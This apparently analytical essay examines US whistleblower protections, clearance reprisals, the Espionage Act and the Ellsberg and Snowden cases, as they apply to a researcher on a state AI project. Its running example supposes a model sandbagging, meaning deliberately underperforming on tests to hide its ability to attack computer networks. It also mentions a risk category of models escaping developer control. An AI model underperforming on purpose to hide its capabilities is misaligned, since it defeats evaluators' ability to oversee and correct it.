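In January 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. An order in March covered Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). In August Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or leaking intelligence. One of them was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI.

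Few of these people had made anything like a protected disclosure, and many had already left government, so losing a clearance mattered less to them. The most relevant case is Mark Zaid's, a lawyer on the March list. Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) notes that Zaid represented the employee who filed the Ukraine complaint. A national-security whistleblower may need a lawyer who can lawfully read the evidence, so revoking lawyers' clearances can weaken complaints without any action against the people who make them.

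Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the government from applying the order to him. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the ruling did not cover the 14 other people the order targeted. Ali wrote that the case involved "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025).

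The government appealed on 6 January 2026, and the appeals court agreed to speed up the case (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). The government's main argument is that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, 2026). At the hearing in May, its lawyer went further and claimed that courts could not review a president's revocation of a clearance even if the reason was the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360, *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, 2026).

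If Ali's reasoning is upheld, it will help whistleblowers somewhat, but Zaid had an easier case than most of them would. The president named him in a public order along with political opponents, which made the motive easier to see. The researcher with the sandbagging result would more likely get a letter from a security office about mishandled files. Gathering scores and transcripts for a complaint could easily give that office something to cite, much as OpenAI cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed the three safety staff.

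### What the law forbids

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act does not forbid reprisals. *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (Berry, 2014) explains that an employee who suffers one can only use the Act's procedure again to report the reprisal to Congress.

In 2010 Congress banned reprisals for complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general but said little about enforcement. DeVine writes that President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in October 2012, set out the first detailed protections for intelligence staff. The directive covered jobs and clearances, and Congress turned most of it into law in 2014. Contractor staff didn't get similar statutory protection until January 2018.

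Two sections of the law now provide most of the protection. One of them, section 3234 of the U.S. Code, protects jobs at the CIA, the NSA and four other named agencies, and at their contractors. It also covers any body the president designates as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence. Managers may not dismiss, demote or reassign someone, or threaten to, for making a lawful report to a supervisor, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or a member of an intelligence committee.

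The employee must reasonably believe that the report shows law-breaking, abuse of authority, mismanagement, gross waste, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The belief does not have to be correct. The report can be oral, and it can be part of the employee's normal duties, so an evaluator does not lose protection just because reporting bad test results is part of the job.

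A contractor may not punish an employee merely because an agency official asks it to. But it may obey a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official has authority to give, which could include an order to take someone off the project.

Section 3341(j) protects clearances at every executive agency and military department and at their contractors. It lists reports to supervisors, inspectors general and the director, and complaints that follow the ICWPA procedure. Unlike the section on jobs, it does not list direct reports to members of the intelligence committees. It provides only that nothing in the list authorises action against an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". A researcher who reports directly to a senator on the intelligence committee, without first going to the inspector general, therefore has clearer protection for the job than for the clearance it requires.

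The remedies for a lost clearance are weak in several ways:

- The employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year if the agency says it is investigating, and the agency head can extend it to prevent "imminent harm".
- The agency first decides for itself whether it retaliated. If the report contributed to the decision, the agency can still win by showing that it would probably have done the same anyway, with "utmost deference" to its own view of the security threat.
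- An employee who wins can get back the job and lost pay, but no more than $300,000 in compensatory damages.
- The next appeal goes to the director of national intelligence, and the section gives no right to go to court.

The law directs agencies to let government employees keep their employment status during an appeal where practicable. This could help an NSA researcher, but the law does not extend the same protection to contractor staff.

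An employee who has completed the agency's process can also ask the Intelligence Community inspector general for an external review. The DoD Inspector General procedures set a 60-day deadline for the request. The Intelligence Community inspector general may then convene a panel of three inspectors general but does not have to. Under the U.S. Code, the panel has 270 days to finish and can only recommend that the agency take corrective action. The agency head has 90 days to consider the recommendation and report back, and may reject it.

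Suppose the project suspends the researcher's clearance for 365 days and then revokes it. If the inspector general takes the normal maximum of 180 days to investigate, the panel takes 270 and the agency takes 90 to answer, the whole process lasts 905 days, or about two and a half years, not counting the time between stages. Even if the researcher won on every point, the decision would come long after the training run had finished.

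Both sections also have an exception for urgent dismissals. They do not apply if an agency head uses special powers to fire the employee at the same time, in most cases by finding that this is "in the interest of the United States", and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. The notice gives Congress a chance to object, which an ordinary reprisal might not. But under this exception, the most drastic response to a whistleblower can also remove their legal protection.

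The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill that would have abolished the $300,000 limit and made agencies justify clearance decisions against whistleblowers with "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard. It would also have banned revealing a whistleblower's identity as a reprisal and let the whistleblower sue. The intelligence part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which passed that December, contains none of these provisions. The committee's more modest bill for the following year would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security directions within seven days, which addresses the delay in the complaint about Gabbard but not the risk to anyone's clearance.

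### Protection depends on the employer

Outside the intelligence agencies, different laws protect jobs. The table shows the main law for each place a researcher might work on a state project.

| The researcher's position | Main law against job reprisals | What kind of mismanagement counts | Who decides the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA employee, or employee of an NSA contractor | Section 3234 | Any | The agency, after an inspector general investigates |
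| Member of the armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Gross | An inspector general investigates, then the military decides |
| Civilian in a military AI office outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act | Gross | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal court |
| Federal employee of the Energy Department, outside its intelligence office | Whistleblower Protection Act | Gross | The board, then a federal court |
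| Employee of a contractor running an Energy Department laboratory | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Gross, and connected to a federal contract or grant | The agency, then a federal court |
| Employee of a company with an ordinary Pentagon contract | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Gross, and connected to a Pentagon contract or grant | The agency, then a federal court |

All these laws also cover reports of law-breaking, abuse of authority, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though under the contractor laws, most of these must relate to a federal contract or grant.

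The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is much stronger than section 3234. Berry notes that the board can order an agency to restore an employee's position and pay compensation, and that an employee who loses can appeal to a court. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the agency needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the Act depends on the board for enforcement, and the board could not decide appeals for about six months of 2025 because it had too few members.

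A later amendment may matter more for a state project. Federal employees at the Energy Department can take classified information directly to Congress and keep their protection if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. With such evidence, they would have an easier route to Congress than NSA employees, who would normally have to start with an inspector general. But most people at the nuclear laboratories work for contractors, so this right would not cover them.

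The contractor laws let employees report to members of Congress, inspectors general, officials responsible for the contract and certain managers at their company. If the agency rejects an employee's claim or fails to decide it in time, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. Laboratory staff can also use a separate Energy Department scheme for contractor employees. None of these laws gives anyone a new right to disclose classified information.

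Neither contractor law protects a contractor's employee whose report concerns an intelligence agency's activity, or who discovered the problem while working for one. If a company has contracts with both the NSA and an ordinary military office, two of its engineers who notice the same fault in the same model might have different rights.

Some contractor staff may have no protection against dismissal under any of these laws. Section 3234 names six intelligence agencies and the FBI has its own rules, but the exclusions cover all 18 parts of the intelligence community. Contractor staff at bodies such as army intelligence and the Energy Department's intelligence office therefore appear to fall outside both sets of laws, unless the president has designated their agency under section 3234.

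Military law protects service members who report to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command, and it counts a retaliatory investigation as itself a reprisal. But DeVine points out that the law provides no procedure for handling classified information in such a report.

Claims about clearances are handled separately for all these employees. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the inspectors general's shared website, directs those claims to the agency's inspector general and most claims about other reprisals elsewhere. A laboratory scientist could therefore ask a jury to decide whether a dismissal was retaliatory, but not whether the clearance decision that led to it was. The third premise is too pessimistic about direct dismissals outside the intelligence agencies, but largely right about clearances everywhere.

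### Whether the sandbagging result qualifies

All these laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger," and the Federal Circuit explained how to apply it in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The court said the board should consider how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back.

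A model that hides its ability to attack computer networks could cause serious harm. The timing of that harm is harder to establish, because nobody can say when, or whether, the model would use that ability. Its likelihood is even harder to establish. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the model is sandbagging and a one-in-ten chance that a sandbagging model would cause a disaster after deployment. The overall chance of disaster is then about 7%. An engineer would not accept a 7% chance that a bridge would collapse, but a lawyer for the AI project could call the danger speculative. Chambers described conditions to which park visitors had already been exposed, whereas the researcher would be forecasting a danger.

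The researcher might do better by alleging mismanagement. Ordinary whistleblower cases require "gross" mismanagement, which is a demanding standard. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), which concerned an employee's criticism of a new quality programme, the Federal Circuit required an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. Reasonable people could disagree about the alleged sandbagging, since the managers' innocent explanation could be right.

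Section 3234 no longer has that problem, because it now requires only "mismanagement", not "gross mismanagement". An NSA researcher could argue that managers mismanaged the project by continuing to rely on a test after new wording had changed its result. The managers would answer that this was only a policy disagreement. But the legal standard is whether the researcher's belief was reasonable, and two sets of scores are good evidence that it was. So the intelligence agencies may accept a wider range of reports than other employers but give the people who make them weaker remedies.

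A binding regulation on suspected sandbagging would help researchers in every workplace, because ignoring the regulation could count as a violation, and they would not need to prove that a disaster was likely.

### AI whistleblower laws and classified evidence

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees at frontier AI companies who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to managers, federal authorities or the state's attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

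California's SB 53 would do little to protect someone inside a federal AI project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". California also cannot authorise anyone to receive federal secrets, so a researcher who sent classified test scores to the state's attorney general could be prosecuted. SB 53 would still help someone reporting unclassified evidence at a private company, including one whose models the government only tests.

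The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would protect reports of dangers to public safety and of security weaknesses that could let foreign states steal model weights or secret methods. That could help the people at private companies who say their employers ignore spying. The act would also stop companies from using employment contracts to take away employees' rights under the act.

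Even if Congress passed the bill, an employee with classified evidence would still need a recipient with the right clearance and a need to know. The bill's reporting channels were designed for private companies, and it sets up no secure procedure for getting classified evidence to Congress. It would also use the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", so a researcher would still have to prove that an uncertain harm is likely enough.

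### How often reprisal claims succeed

In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies, carried out by the intelligence community inspector general's office. The agencies had found in the whistleblower's favour only once, and that case took 742 days.

Some of the other 189 claims must have been weak, since an employee facing dismissal for good reasons may still blame retaliation. The review also dates from before Congress extended protection to contractors and widened the definition of mismanagement. But a success rate of about 0.5% is very low even for a mixed set of claims, and agencies still make the first decision about their own conduct.

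Potential whistleblowers will judge the system partly by results like these. DeVine warns that employees who lack confidence in the protections may leave wrongdoing unreported or take classified information outside the official channels.

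## Public disclosure, the Espionage Act and the Ellsberg case

Some staff who distrust the official channels will consider going to a newspaper. The argument's fourth premise is that doing so with classified evidence is a crime, whatever the motive. This is close to accurate as a summary of US law, and the exceptions are narrow. Daniel Ellsberg, the best-known leaker in American history, avoided prison only because the government broke the law while pursuing him, and no court ruled that his disclosure was lawful.

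### What the Espionage Act forbids

No single US statute bans every leak of classified information. Prosecutors mostly rely on the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917, about two months after the United States entered the First World War. The part that matters most to an insider is section 793(d) of Title 18. Under the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, a person commits this crime if four things are true:

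1. The person lawfully has, or has access to, a document or other object relating to the national defence, or information relating to it.
2. If it is information and not an object, the person has reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation.
3. The person passes it, or tries to pass it, to someone not entitled to receive it.
4. The person does this wilfully.

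It is also a crime to keep such material wilfully after an official who is entitled to it has demanded it back.

Section 793(e), which Congress added in 1950, applies to people who have the material without authorisation, such as a former employee who kept a document. They break the law by passing it on, or by keeping it even if nobody has asked them to hand it over. Each offence under either provision carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors can charge several disclosures as separate offences.

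Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, note that the second element does not apply to documents. Prosecutors would therefore have slightly less to prove against a researcher who gave a reporter the test logs than against one who only described them.

Section 798 protects a narrower group of secrets, including codes, cryptographic systems and communications intelligence. Unlike section 793, it covers only classified information and expressly forbids publishing it. The maximum sentence is also ten years. Section 798 could matter a good deal in an AI project run by the NSA, because it might cover evidence of how well a model breaks ciphers or helps intercept foreign messages.

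The researcher with the sandbagging result would struggle to dispute most of the elements of section 793(d). The researcher had lawful access to the scores, and a reporter without a clearance is not entitled to them. A government model that can break into computer networks plainly relates to national defence. The nondisclosure agreement included a warning about prosecution, which helps to prove wilfulness. The researcher's lawyers would have the most room to argue about whether the scores could do any harm.

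### Defence information and classified information

Section 793 does not mention classification. Congress wrote it more than twenty years before 1940, when presidents began to classify information by executive order. The section protects information "relating to the national defense", which Congress did not define. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly, to cover the armed forces and related preparations for war. The court rejected the argument that the phrase was too vague, because prosecutors also had to prove a guilty state of mind.

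Later rulings narrowed the phrase a little. Edmund Heine had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled largely from magazines, books and other public sources. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because the armed forces had not tried to keep these facts secret. Prosecutors now have to show that the government held the information closely and that its release could damage the United States or help an enemy.

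In theory, a classification stamp is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conviction. A jury could convict someone who leaked an unmarked but carefully guarded test result, and should acquit someone who leaked a harmless document marked Top Secret. In practice, the stamp helps prosecutors a great deal. Mulligan and Elsea find that courts tend to accept the government's claim of damage with little discussion.

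The government sometimes loses this argument. In 2010 a grand jury indicted Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, on ten felony charges after he gave the *Baltimore Sun* information about what he saw as mismanagement. The case weakened when it emerged that much of the material was unclassified or had already been discussed publicly by other officials. Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of an NSA computer, and received a year's probation and community service. The judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

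Under the harm test, better evidence that an AI model is dangerous makes it easier for prosecutors to show that the evidence could help another country, because the danger usually lies in what the model can do.

The fourth premise probably does not hold for a private company's own test results, because the government has not been guarding them.

### Why courts disregard the motive

The prosecution of Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, was the main case in which courts decided how the Act applies to press leaks. In 1984 he sent three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine he hoped to work for. He said he wanted the public to understand the Soviet naval threat, but the government said he was after money and a job. A jury convicted him in 1985, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

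On appeal, Morison argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies and that the First Amendment protected leaks to the press. Judge Donald Russell (1988) rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Samuel Loring Morison*. Section 794 of the Act already covers people who pass secrets to foreign governments, with penalties that include death, so section 793(d) would have little purpose if it also covered only spies. Section 793(d) also contains no exception for reporters. Russell concluded that an employee who stole secret documents could not gain constitutional protection by giving them to a newspaper.

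Under the trial judge's instructions, Morison acted wilfully if he deliberately did something he knew was illegal. A person can knowingly break the law for good reasons, so a good motive does not rebut the charge. The trial judge struck out testimony about Morison's patriotism, and the appeals court upheld that decision too.

Russell's colleague J. Harvie Wilkinson took the free-speech problem more seriously. Courts often weigh the value of news against the government's interest in restricting it, but Wilkinson thought they should not do so here, because judges would need sensitive technical information and generally lack the expertise to evaluate it. He also feared that one unhappy employee could derail a programme that elected officials had approved.

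Both points apply to AI. A judge would find it at least as hard to decide whether a jump in test scores means a model is sandbagging. But Wilkinson conceded that the public cannot hold officials accountable over material it does not know exists, which weakens his case for leaving the decision to those officials.

The third judge, James Dickson Phillips, agreed only with reservations. He wondered whether any defence information could fail a test that requires only the potential to do harm, and he thought Congress should write a more careful law. Congress has not done so. A public-interest defence would need new legislation or a sharp change of direction by the courts.

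One judge has since required more proof of bad intent, ruling in *United States v. Rosen* (2006) that prosecutors had to show a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. The defendants were two lobbyists who had received secrets, and the ruling concerned information passed on by word of mouth, not documents. The government dropped the case in 2009, and judges in later cases declined to require an intent to do harm. Mulligan and Elsea reported that, as of 2023, nobody had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified a leak.

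### Sentences

Motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring charges, what sentence a judge imposes and whether a president grants clemency. President Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001. Most people convicted of leaking to the press have received far less than the maximum sentence.

| Defendant | Subject of the disclosure | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shamai Leibowitz, FBI contract translator | Reportedly, wiretapped calls of the Israeli embassy | 20 months (2010) |
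| Chelsea Manning, army intelligence analyst | Diplomatic cables, video of an airstrike that killed civilians, and other files | 35 years (2013), which President Obama cut short in 2017 |
| Stephen Kim, State Department contractor | North Korea's nuclear plans | 13 months (2014) |
| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | A CIA operation to give Iran flawed nuclear blueprints | 42 months (2015) |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Russian attempts to hack US election systems | 63 months (2018) |

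Sterling's case is the most worrying for someone with a safety concern. He first told the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee that the Iran operation was dangerous. A jury later found that he had also disclosed the operation to a *New York Times* reporter, which he denies. His report to the committee was lawful, but it did not protect him from charges over the disclosure to the reporter.

Rank may also matter. David Petraeus, a former general and CIA director, gave classified material to his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. His defenders can point out that he was not trying to get the secrets published, but a junior researcher still has little reason to expect such a light sentence.

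Wilkinson had predicted that a "political firestorm" would make it rare for governments to prosecute people who exposed real misconduct. The Drake case only partly supports this, because the government did prosecute him and was embarrassed only after he had spent more than a year facing the possibility of decades in prison.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, no longer believed that the United States could win the Vietnam War. He commissioned a secret history of American involvement, partly so that later officials could learn from it. A Pentagon task force finished the 47-volume history in 1969. Officials classified it Top Secret, and the Pentagon made only 15 copies.

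The study became famous as the Pentagon Papers. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) describes the findings that the first newspaper articles reported from it. The United States had carried out secret raids on North Vietnam for months before August 1964, when Congress authorised a wider war. Officials had drafted the resolution for Congress before the reported attacks on US ships that were supposed to justify it. In April 1965 President Johnson decided to send ground troops on the offensive and hid this change of strategy from the public.

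Ellsberg knew much of this history firsthand. He had worked at the Pentagon in 1964 and 1965, spent two years in Vietnam and drafted part of the study. By 1969 he was back at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the Pentagon and held a copy of the study. His clearance allowed him to read all of it. He concluded that successive presidents had chosen to continue a war they did not expect to win, and believed Richard Nixon was about to do the same. In October 1969 he began copying the study with the help of Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague.

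Ellsberg tried members of Congress before he went to the newspapers. In November 1969 he gave part of the study to Senator J. William Fulbright, a leading critic of the war who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright asked the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, for an official copy. Laird refused, and Fulbright did not release what he had. In January 1971 Ellsberg approached Senator George McGovern, another opponent of the war, who seemed interested at first but then declined. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel read from the papers at a subcommittee hearing that June, but by then they were already front-page news.

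Ellsberg spent about 16 months looking for a member of Congress who would make the study public before he let Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter, see it in March 1971. He had approached people with both the power and the motive to release it. His experience suggests that even a sympathetic listener with legal protection may be reluctant to break secrecy rules.

Ellsberg had no statutory procedure to follow. The 1998 Act might not have helped him much even if it had existed, because a history of military and diplomatic decisions is not obviously about an "intelligence activity". A lawyer could also have called his complaint a disagreement over policy, although the study contained strong evidence that officials had misled Congress.

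### New York Times v. United States

The *Times* published its first article on 13 June 1971. The government sued, and on 15 June a judge temporarily stopped the series after three instalments. The *Washington Post* then obtained the papers and began its own series on 18 June, so the government sued it too. The Supreme Court heard both cases on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later, by six votes to three.

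In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court issued an unsigned, three-paragraph opinion. It held that a government seeking to stop publication in advance (prior restraint) must meet a heavy burden of justification, and that the government had not met it in this case. The justices could not agree on much more, so all nine wrote or joined separate opinions.

In *New York Times v United States*, the court did not decide whether the government could punish the newspapers after publication, and it gave Ellsberg no right to hand over the papers. Justice Byron White voted for the newspapers but wrote that he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" in cases where he would not block publication.

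The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets. It came closest with Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose defence information. The court released him because he had already spent five years in a British prison. A newspaper would therefore be fairly safe printing an AI researcher's evidence, but the researcher would risk prosecution.

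Even the newspaper's position could be weaker than it was in 1971. Justice William Douglas read the list of documents the government most wanted to protect and found that they were all history, none more recent than 1968. Justice Potter Stewart, also in the majority, would have stopped publication if it were sure to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An article explaining how to build the government's current model would come closer to meeting that standard, as the hydrogen bomb article did in 1979. A report that the model had failed a safety test, without technical details, would be much harder to block.

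### The case against Ellsberg

Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities in Boston on 28 June 1971. By the end of the year he faced charges of conspiracy, theft of government property and violating the Espionage Act, which together carried up to 115 years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Russo.

At the 1973 trial in Los Angeles, Ellsberg's lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers. The prosecution objected, and Judge William Matthew Byrne did not let Ellsberg answer. Ellsberg later recalled that when his lawyer told Byrne he had never heard of a defendant who could not tell the jury why he had acted, Byrne replied that the lawyer was hearing of one now.

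The prosecution collapsed because of government misconduct. In September 1971 a secret White House team had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for information that would discredit him. Byrne learned of this in April 1973. It then emerged that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap and that the records were missing. During the trial, a senior Nixon aide had also asked Byrne about his interest in becoming FBI director. On 11 May 1973 Byrne dismissed all the charges and ruled out a new trial, because the government's conduct had "incurably infected" the prosecution.

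The dismissal did not settle whether an insider may disclose secrets in the public interest. The jury never reached a verdict, and no appeals court considered how the Act applied to Ellsberg. When Morison later pointed out how rarely the government had used the Act against leakers, the appeals court treated the Ellsberg case as a prosecution cut short by misconduct, not as a sign that leaks were lawful.

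In 2021, aged 90, Ellsberg publicised a classified study of the 1958 Taiwan crisis that he had kept for about fifty years. He invited prosecutors to charge him so that he could challenge the Espionage Act in court. They did not charge him, and he died in 2023.

### Whether the papers shortened the war

It is unclear how much the Pentagon Papers helped to end the war, so they are uncertain evidence that an unlawful warning can succeed where official channels fail. Ellsberg himself doubted that they had much direct effect. Kobrick notes that polls in 1970 already showed that most Americans thought the war was a mistake. More than half of the US troops had left Vietnam by the time the *Times* published. The study ended before Nixon took office, so he could treat it as an embarrassment for the Democrats. He bombed North Vietnam heavily in 1972, won re-election that November in 49 of the 50 states,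 and signed a peace agreement only in January 1973.

The better argument for the importance of the Pentagon Papers is indirect. The leak led Nixon's aides to set up the team that broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and some of its members later organised the Watergate burglary. Nixon's attempts to hide such crimes weakened him and forced him to resign in August 1974. Congress had already banned further bombing from 15 August 1973. Ellsberg believed that a stronger Nixon would have resumed bombing and continued the war for years. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also later claimed that Watergate had prevented them from enforcing the peace agreement.

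Both men had an obvious reason to blame Watergate for South Vietnam's defeat in 1975. Some historians think the two men expected the South to lose and wanted only a "decent interval" before it did. Congress was also tired of the war and might have stopped the bombing even without the scandal. The indirect effect is plausible, but it depended on officials reacting to the leak by committing crimes and getting caught, which an AI researcher cannot rely on.

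Even on Ellsberg's account, the process was slow. The bombing ban took effect 26 months after the first article and nearly four years after he started copying the papers, far longer than a frontier training run.

### How an AI warning would differ

The Pentagon Papers were persuasive because officials had written them. A reader did not need to trust Ellsberg, or know anything about military strategy, to see that the government had said one thing and planned another. The sandbagging result, by contrast, needs interpreting, and outside experts could not repeat the test without the secret model. The officials in charge could quote other experts who disagreed, and most readers would have no way to tell who was right.

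The papers' age also made them safer to publish. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. Ellsberg had also kept four volumes about peace negotiations from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt diplomacy. Both facts are reasons to doubt officials who predict disaster whenever a secret gets out.

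The Ellsberg case is less reassuring as a precedent for AI, because a month-old evaluation could still help a rival. A researcher could hold back the most sensitive parts, as Ellsberg did, but a disclosure without the tasks, scores and transcripts might convince nobody. The *New York Times* also spent about three months studying the Pentagon Papers before it printed anything, which could be too long for a warning about a training run.

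Some evidence from a state project would be closer to what Ellsberg had. For example, a manager might write in a memo that the model was probably sandbagging, then assure Congress that the tests were sound. Anyone could understand that contradiction, and a rival would learn much less from it than from the test data. Giving the memo to a reporter would still be a crime if its release could harm national defence, but the memo would be much more likely than the test data to change people's minds. In the running example no such memo exists, because the managers sincerely believe their explanation.

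### Ellsberg's advice to act sooner

In later life Ellsberg often told officials not to wait, as he had, until a war had begun and the bombs were falling before taking documents to Congress and the press. His biggest regret was not disclosing the evidence he had in his Pentagon safe in 1964 that the Johnson administration was deceiving Congress about Vietnam. Wayne Morse, one of only two senators to vote against the resolution authorising the war, told him years later that the resolution would never have got out of committee if Ellsberg had handed over the evidence at the time.

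Morse could not have known that, since the resolution passed the House unanimously and the Senate by 88 to 2. But Ellsberg was right that his evidence would have been worth more in 1964 than in 1971. A warning about an AI model is likewise worth more before anyone deploys the model.

Critics reply that this advice leaves out the harm early disclosure can do. An official who acts early, rather than waiting for a finished record, releases plans that might change, evidence that might be wrong and secrets that an enemy can still use. An early leak in 1964 might have prevented a war, but one from an AI project might help a rival catch up.

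The problem grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose 100 researchers in a project see the same ambiguous result, publishing it would be a mistake, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a mathematical version of Wilkinson's worry about the single employee. The real figure should be lower, because colleagues influence one another and the prospect of prison deters most people.

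That prospect also discourages people who would be right to publish. Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life in prison and went ahead anyway, but few people would accept that for a danger they think is only two-thirds likely to be real. The researchers most willing to take the risk will often be the most certain, who may not have the best evidence.

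## The Snowden case and the position of contractors

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, went to journalists in 2013 even though he had a statutory procedure for taking secrets to Congress, which Ellsberg had lacked. His case tests three of the argument's premises again: that the lawful channels fit badly, that the people who use them have little protection, and that going public is a crime. It also raises a problem more sharply than Ellsberg's does: a court had approved the first programme Snowden exposed, and the committees that receive whistleblowers' complaints already knew about it.

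### A career on company payrolls

Snowden did most of his classified work as an employee of private companies. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he started as a contractor on a CIA project, joined the CIA itself in August 2006 as an entry-level technician, and left in 2009 for an NSA contractor that Dell then bought. From March 2012 he looked after computer systems for Dell at an NSA site in Hawaii. A year later he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, to analyse foreign hackers.

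In June 2012 Snowden, then an NSA contractor, installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When an NSA manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who was responsible, Snowden replied to everyone, copied in a much more senior official and accused the manager of "finger-pointing". The NSA employee in charge of the contract told him that no contractor should ever criticise a government manager like that, whether or not the contractor agreed with the manager. The manager later said he had objected to the distribution list, not the content. The dispute was trivial, but a contractor's researcher on a state AI project might get the same answer for challenging an official's reading of a test result.

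A few weeks later, on 12 July, Snowden began copying files in bulk. The committee presents him as a resentful employee. He may well have been one, but he could also have sincerely objected to surveillance, and his motives don't determine whether the surveillance was lawful.

### The telephone-records programme

After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government surveillance requests in secret, approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog whose members read the classified files.

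The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that it was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then follow that number's contacts for three steps, or "hops". If every number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, one search would reach 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and 1,000,000 at the third.

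Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Few people reading it would have guessed that it also allowed the NSA to collect nearly everyone's phone records every day. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining how the statute permitted the programme until 29 August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and twelve weeks after a newspaper revealed the programme.

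### From the Senate hearing to Moscow

On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". This was false. A truthful answer would have revealed a secret programme at a public hearing, but Clapper could have declined to answer. In June, after Snowden's disclosures, he apologised for a "clearly erroneous" reply and said he had been thinking of a different programme, and nobody prosecuted him.

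Snowden later called this testimony his "breaking point". It may have hardened his decision to publish, but he had already been copying files for eight months and had first written to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012.

In May Snowden told his supervisor that he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. *The Guardian* published its first article on 5 June, and he named himself as the source four days later. On 14 June prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and with offences under sections 793(d) and 798. Eric Holder, who was attorney general at the time, said in 2016, after leaving office, that Snowden had performed a "public service" by starting a debate but should still face punishment. On the fourth premise, the case is similar to Ellsberg's, because even a former official who saw public value in the disclosure did not think it excused the crime.

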